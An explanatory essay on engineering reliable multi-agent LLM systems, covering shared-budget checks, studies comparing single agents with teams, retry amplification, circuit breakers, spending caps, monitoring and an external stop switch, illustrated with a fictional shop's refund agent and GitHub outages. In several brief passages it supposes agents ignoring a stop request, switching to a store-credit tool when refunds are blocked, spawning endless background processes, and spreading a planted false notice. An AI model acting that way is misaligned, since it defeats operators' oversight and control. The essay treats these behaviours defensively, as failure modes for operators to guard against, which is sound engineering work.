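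Giving agents different job titles does little to make them independent. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined a framework that assigns each agent its own area of expertise. Agents running on GPT-5 agreed immediately and unanimously in over 90% of cases. When the researchers called every agent an "assistant" instead, accuracy rose slightly, from 53.4% to 54.4%. Agents may agree because they are all right, so the earlier finding by Bhardwaj and colleagues that two agents on one model tend to fail on the same tasks is more direct evidence.

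Agents that use the same model may also compete badly for a limited resource. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) had 11 agents play a game won by making the less popular choice. A single agent with a stronger model had a small advantage over the rest, but when six agents had the stronger model, they lost to the five weaker ones. This is consistent with the idea that agents on the same model choose alike, but one to three runs per setting are too few to confirm it.

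### Two agents and one $100,000 budget

Agents can also break a shared rule even when each behaves correctly. In Sterling's example, a system has $100,000 to spend. Agent A may spend $45,000, agent B may spend $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the system. Either purchase alone fits the budget, so both agents buy, and the system spends $105,000.

Database engineers call this write skew. Two programs each check that a condition holds, then change different records, and the two changes together break the condition. The fault can occur even when no money is involved. Sterling works on medical billing in Arizona, where the number of drug tests a public programme covers depends on how recently the patient tested positive. A billing agent with an out-of-date record could approve a test that a new result has made ineligible.

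Sterling lets agents propose changes and has one component, the "meta-agent", accept or reject them. The meta-agent decides by running a fixed list of checks rather than by calling a language model. Sterling proves that if the system starts within its rules, it stays within them, whatever the agents propose. The proof doesn't help if a rule is wrong. A rule about one agent's data can stay with that agent, but any rule that involves two agents' data belongs to the meta-agent.

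In the fictional shop, A might buy stock and B might buy advertising. The Payments service should own their budget because all the money leaves through it, so it can refuse a purchase. It stores the total, the amount spent and the amount reserved for purchases in progress. The amounts spent and reserved must never add up to more than the total. When B asks for $60,000, the service runs one database command:

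```sql
UPDATE budget
SET reserved = reserved + 60000
WHERE id = 7
  AND spent + reserved + 60000 <= total;
```

The database performs the check and the change as one indivisible step. If the money isn't available, the command changes nothing and the service refuses the request. Suppose A asks first, and its purchase then costs less than expected:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
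| Start | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| A reserves $45,000 | $0 | $45,000 | $55,000 |
| B asks for $60,000 and the service refuses | $0 | $45,000 | $55,000 |
| A pays $38,000 and the service releases the rest | $38,000 | $0 | $62,000 |
| B asks again and reserves $60,000 | $38,000 | $60,000 | $2,000 |
| B pays $60,000 | $98,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

Each reservation needs an idempotency key, or a repeated request could reserve the money twice. It also needs an expiry time, so that an agent that crashes doesn't tie up the money indefinitely. But once a payment has started, its reservation must stay in place until the provider reports the outcome. Otherwise, the service could promise the same money to the other agent.

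The shop could avoid the shared check by giving each agent its own $50,000 budget. Then the agents could never overspend, but B couldn't make its $60,000 purchase even if A bought nothing.

### Single agents and teams compared

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task set and design. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. The other three used an orchestrating agent to direct the work, debate among the agents, or both. Every design had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget.

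| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so the best team raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

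The structure of the work explains much of the difference. Agents can research a company's filings, news and operations at the same time, while each step in the game depends on the one before. One team had one agent look up a recipe, a second check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third make the item. A single agent did the whole job in three steps.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, though the small gain in office work was an exception. The statistical model behind this finding predicts only about 37% of the variation in results, and the software and command-line tests used just 20 tasks each.

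Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many results were wrong. Measured by failed tasks, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Across all the tests, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, separate agents 37.0% and orchestrated teams 46.3%. Having an orchestrator check the work therefore made up for most of the loss, but orchestrated teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

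Other comparisons also favour a single agent in most cases. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same budget of thinking tokens. The single agent matched or beat five team designs unless something impaired its use of context. In *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), Fu, Fang and colleagues tested six team designs with GPT-4.1 on 3,302 tasks, three times each. Five designs scored 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points below a single agent. The sixth, which revises its agents' instructions as it goes, scored 3 points above the single agent and used 27% more tokens.

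Fu and colleagues also traced how one team's answers to 371 mathematics problems changed. In 36 problems, the first agent's answer was right but the team's final answer was wrong. The opposite happened in only six.

A carefully designed division of work can still improve accuracy. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that automatically designed teams of agents did worse than one model that answered five times and took the most common answer, while costing up to ten times as much. They then designed a team by hand for 588 problems about investors' trades. Some agents extracted prices, others each did the calculations for one investor, and ordinary code passed data between them and compared the results to pick the winner. With GPT-5, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 96.5% at a similar cost, though part of that gain may come from using code for the final comparison rather than from dividing the work.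 With the weaker GPT-4o, the hand-designed team did not help.

Adding agents raises total token use even when each agent uses fewer tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents developed applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the teams grew.

Most of these comparisons used models that are now old. Newer models will often pass the 45% mark alone, so teams would add less if the tendency still holds. Refunds look hard to divide in any case, because the agent must find the order before it can decide on the refund. The investigation of the slow checkout page is easier to divide, because separate agents with read-only access could examine the code, the database and the payment provider's settings at the same time. A single agent could then compare their findings.

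### Which principles carry over

| Principle | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data ownership | Carries over | A service can enforce a shared limit whether its callers are agents or ordinary programs |
| Bounded context | Carries over with a change | Code has to translate terms into typed fields, because an agent may mix up their meanings |
| Single responsibility | Carries over with a change | The shop should divide agents by the data and permissions they need, since job titles in a prompt change little |
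| Independent deployment | Fails for agents that share a model or exchange prose | One model update can change them all, and no contract covers their wording |

The shop can recover some of the benefit of independent deployment by putting an agent behind a typed operation. The team that owns the service would fix the agent's model version and test each new version before switching. It could also replace the agent with ordinary code without requiring any caller to change.

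## Overload and cascading failure

The shop's agents depend on the same few services, so a problem in one service can affect all of them, however the shop divides its refund work. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large systems, defines a cascading failure as one that grows through positive feedback. For example, one overloaded server crashes, the remaining servers have to take its requests, and they crash too.

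Failures can spread between components in two ways. In a capacity failure, a component receives more calls than it can handle and replies late, returns errors or stops. In a content failure, it replies on time with a wrong answer, and other components act on it. GitHub, which hosts software developers' code, had a content failure on 23 April 2026, when its merge queue combined proposed changes incorrectly and undid earlier work. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. Adding servers can relieve an overload, but it would not have prevented these incorrect merges.

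### How retries multiply

A retry helps when a fault is brief, but it adds load when the cause is overload. Suppose a refund call passes through the host, the gateway and an MCP server on its way to the Payments service, and each makes up to three attempts. If Payments is down, the host makes three calls, the gateway turns them into nine, and the MCP server turns those into 27:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

In Google's example, three layers that each make four attempts produce 64 attempts in total. An engineer on DZone described a slow inventory service that received between nine and 27 calls for a single click.

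An agent can multiply the calls again by reacting to the error. If `issue_refund` fails, the agent might try `issue_refund_v2` and then a tool that grants store credit. Payments would receive 27 calls for each operation, or 81 for one ticket. A limit of 30 calls a minute on each operation would not stop any of them. The customer might also end up with both a refund and a credit, since an idempotency key for one operation doesn't cover another.

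Retries made a large outage at GitHub last longer. On 17 August 2026, traffic reached a new peak and overloaded load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. Slow replies then triggered a retry bug in the code editor VS Code. According to GitHub's incident notice (2026), requests to the service that issues tokens for its AI assistant, Copilot, rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Engineers reduced the retries, refused token requests and then let traffic back in gradually.

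### How much traffic agents add

Agents are adding a lot of traffic at GitHub. In October 2025, the company planned for ten times its capacity, but by February 2026 it was designing for 30 times, mainly because of agents. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that monthly commits (saved sets of code changes) had grown since April from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

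This growth shows that agents help fill a service's capacity, but not that their decisions cause outages. The bug of 17 August was in ordinary client code. GitHub's coding agent failed in March because it couldn't log in to its database. The status notice *Issues with Copilot Coding Agent* (2026) reports errors on about 99% of requests during the second of two incidents, "with significant retry amplification". Agents also aren't to blame for every outage. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that November's problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and elsewhere appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions.

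### Time-outs and retry budgets

A time-out limits how long a caller waits for a reply. Google gives an example in which 1,000 requests arrive each second at servers with 1,000 threads in total, and each thread handles one request at a time. A request normally takes a tenth of a second, so 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests, or 50 each second, stop finishing. If the time-out is 100 seconds, each of these holds its thread for that long, and together they need 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads. The servers run out of threads, and about 80% of all requests fail.

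Google recommends setting one deadline at the start of a request and passing the remaining time to each server down the line. A server that has 30 seconds and spends seven on its own work gives the next server 23. An agent's deadline has to cover the whole task, including the time the model takes to respond. Otherwise the agent could keep starting new calls, each within its own time-out.

A retry budget limits retries across many requests. Google's example allows 60 retries a minute in one process, after which failed requests are not retried. Google also advises against retrying at several layers, but extra layers are easy to add by accident. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) describes how this happens with model calls. The LangChain4j framework retries automatically, a general-purpose retry library wrapped around it adds a second loop, and a gateway may add a third.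 For refunds, the shop should let only the host retry and should count the agent's own repeated calls against the same budget.

Retries also need random delays, known as jitter, to spread them out. In *ContinuityBench* (2026), a test of switching between model providers, 100 simultaneous requests moved to a backup that might accept only 15 a minute. The rejected requests all retried together after exactly two seconds, so the backup never recovered.

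*RetryGuard* (2025) switches retries off when a service rejects more than 20% of requests for 30 seconds, then restores them gradually. On a sample application, it cut average response time from 5.17 to 4.02 seconds and rejections from 5% to 4%. The callers in that test were ordinary programs, not AI agents. With retries off, an agent would receive a refusal sooner and might respond by trying another tool.

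### Rate limits, circuit breakers and bulkheads

Rate limits usually count calls per operation or per account. For agents, Klochkova recommends counting calls per user session. The refund agent's host can label every call with its ticket, so the gateway can count all the operations the agent tries for one customer.

Rate limits can spread or cause failures if they are set too high or malfunction. GitHub's *EU* (2025) incident report describes how one customer's data migration strained the billing system in the Swedish region. Engineers raised the rate limit to help, which exhausted a shared load balancer and spread the failure to other services. In September 2025, a faulty rate limiter refused all requests to most Copilot features for 25 minutes (GitHub, 2025).

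A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. It has three states:

- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after too many failures, the breaker refuses every call immediately.
- Half-open: after a pause, it lets a trial call through. Success closes the breaker, and failure opens it again.

On 26 August 2026, one of GitHub's databases became overloaded and had no automatic breaker. Engineers had to reduce the incoming work by hand, and their first limits were slightly too high to protect the database, according to the company's August report (GitHub, 2026).

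Klochkova argues that an agent repeating calls after unclear answers can open a circuit breaker even when the service is healthy. She would count only network errors and time-outs as failures and log other repeated calls separately. Those calls still use capacity, so they also need a limit. The breaker should also cover every operation that depends on the failing service. If it blocks only `issue_refund`, the agent can try to issue store credit instead. This advice comes from engineering practice and reasoning, not from experiments with agents.

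A bulkhead, named after the walls between a ship's compartments, reserves part of a resource for one use. Google suggests letting no client occupy more than 25% of a server's threads. The shop could give refunds a few connections of their own to Payments, so that stuck refunds can't block customers' payments. A cell is a complete copy of the system that serves only some of the customers. Cells protect agents less well if they all use the same model provider. At the peak of a provider fault on 27 August, more than half of Copilot's requests to the Kimi K3 model failed, while other models kept working. A backup model would help in such a case, but only if it has enough capacity and the shop has tested the agent with it.

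### Caps on steps, spending and sub-agents

An agent can also keep looping when every service works. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. The search didn't cover live traffic, so it doesn't show how often such loops run away, and it may have missed some.

The main agent frameworks already let developers cap the number of steps. Hou and colleagues found that developers leave the cap out, set it badly or put it where it doesn't limit the loop. In one project, the loop was inside the code that calls the model. It ran for as long as the model's output included web search calls, and each round added text to the next request. A cap on the agent's outer steps would have counted the whole loop as one step.

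Sub-agents need a shared spending cap. If each agent may start three others, down to three levels below the first agent, one task can create 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. A $1 limit on each would allow $40 of spending, so the host should deduct all their spending from one budget for the task. The host must also track background processes. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email and files responded to harmless requests by starting processes with no end condition.

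### A Payments outage at the shop

The shop might choose these settings, which are starting points to test rather than measured optimums:

| Protection | Setting for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Time-out | 10 seconds per call to Payments, five minutes per ticket |
| Retries | One per refund, made only by the host, and at most five per half hour |
| Rate limit per task | Four calls per ticket across all operations that move money |
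| Circuit breaker | Opens after four faults in a row and allows a trial call after five minutes |
| Bulkhead | At most two refund calls at once, on connections separate from the checkout's |
| Caps per ticket | 30 model calls, $1 of model use and no sub-agents |

Suppose Payments stops replying at 14:00 and recovers at 14:30. A refund request arrives every three minutes:

| Time | What happens | Calls to Payments |
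|---|---|---|
| 14:01 | The first refund times out twice, and the host puts it on hold | 2 |
| 14:04 | The second refund also times out twice, and the breaker opens | 2 |
| 14:07 | The breaker refuses the third refund | 0 |
| 14:10–14:28 | Seven more requests arrive; four serve as trial calls and fail, and the breaker refuses three | 4 |
| 14:31 | Payments works again, but the breaker is still open and refuses a refund | 0 |
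| 14:34 | A trial call succeeds, and the breaker closes | 1 |

Payments receives eight calls during the outage. If each layer had made three attempts and the agent had tried three operations, the same ten tickets would have produced 810 calls. That is 45% of what the service can accept at its limit of one refund a second, so it would take three such agents to overload it.

Eleven refunds are now on hold. The host sends one a minute and finishes at about 14:45. It uses the original idempotency keys because some of the earlier calls may have gone through. While the breaker is open, the host should hide the refund tools and return a message saying the refund is on hold, so that the agent can tell the customer about the delay instead of promising the money.

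### Wrong answers that look like successes

A circuit breaker counts errors and time-outs. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, Payments returns a valid reply with a refund number, so the breaker counts the call as a success and stays closed no matter how many wrong refunds the agent makes.

Wrong information can spread just as smoothly between agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in a team instructions containing one plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in teams with a reviewer. In teams with a central coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached all the agents, but one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% or 15.9% of them, depending on the framework. The test did not measure how often such errors arise.

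Xie and colleagues also built a filter that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims already confirmed. It can block a contradiction or look for outside evidence. The filter kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Checking every claim takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which agents pass errors on. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual agents respond to wrong inputs and used this to predict how errors would spread through a team. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the results, compared with 0.47 for a simple regression.

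The shop can also monitor the results of its refunds. The normal values here are invented:

| What to count | Normal value | Alarm | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds per returned item | One | A second refund | A duplicate under a new key |
| Refunds that staff reverse | One a day | Four in a day | Wrong customers or amounts |
| Refunds per half hour | 10 | 25 | A loop or a successful injection |
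| Share of requests refused | 20% | 40% of the last 50 | A misread rule or order status |

An alarm set too low would annoy the staff with false alarms. If refunds arrive independently and average ten per half hour, chance alone produces 20 or more about once every six days, but 25 or more only about once in 15 months. In a real shop, refunds vary with busy hours and sales, so the alarm should compare each half hour with the same time in earlier weeks. It should pause the agent automatically, because staff take 30 minutes to notice a fault. With the $100 cap, pausing at 25 refunds limits the loss in that half hour to $2,500 instead of $5,000.

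GitHub has made similar changes for ordinary faults. After a configuration error stopped one Copilot feature in June 2026, it said it would add alerts for sudden changes in traffic that error rates don't capture (*Disruption with Copilot next edit suggestions*, 2026). It also now measures failed merges separately, because the many successful reads could hide them. The shop should likewise count refunds separately from order lookups.

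Each of these counts misses some content failures. If an agent sends the usual number of refunds but to the wrong people, the refund volume doesn't change, and reversals rise only after customers complain.

### The stop switch

A stop switch lets a person or an alarm halt the agent. It has to work outside the agent, because the agent might ignore a stop request or be too busy to respond. Revoking the agent's credentials is the most reliable way to block further calls, but it can leave work half done, such as a refund that Payments has sent but the Orders service hasn't recorded.

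On 6 August 2026, during an outage of GitHub's system for running automated jobs, a bug assigned machines jobs that GitHub had already revoked. The machines kept retrying these jobs instead of taking valid ones, so the backlog grew. Engineers had to fix the bug before they could drain the queues, and some lost events had to be triggered again.

The shop could stop its agent in this order:

1. The host starts no new tickets and ends any scripts that the agent has left running.
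2. The authorisation server issues no more tokens to the agent, and Payments rejects the existing ones. Without that second measure, a token could work for up to five more minutes.
3. The saga coordinator, which has its own credential, records the refunds that have already reached the payment provider. It holds everything else, including emails.
4. Staff compare the provider's payments with the shop's orders and correct any differences.
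5. The host restarts the agent with a few tickets at a time.

After a Payments outage, the host can send the held refunds because they are probably correct. If a content failure caused the hold, staff have to review each refund first, because sending them all would pay out more wrong ones.

No published test shows how well these steps work for an agent that moves money, so they rest on engineering advice and lessons from outages of ordinary software. Google warns that code that rarely runs often fails when it is needed. The shop should therefore practise the stop regularly with simulated refunds, including one that the payment provider has issued but the order records don't yet show.
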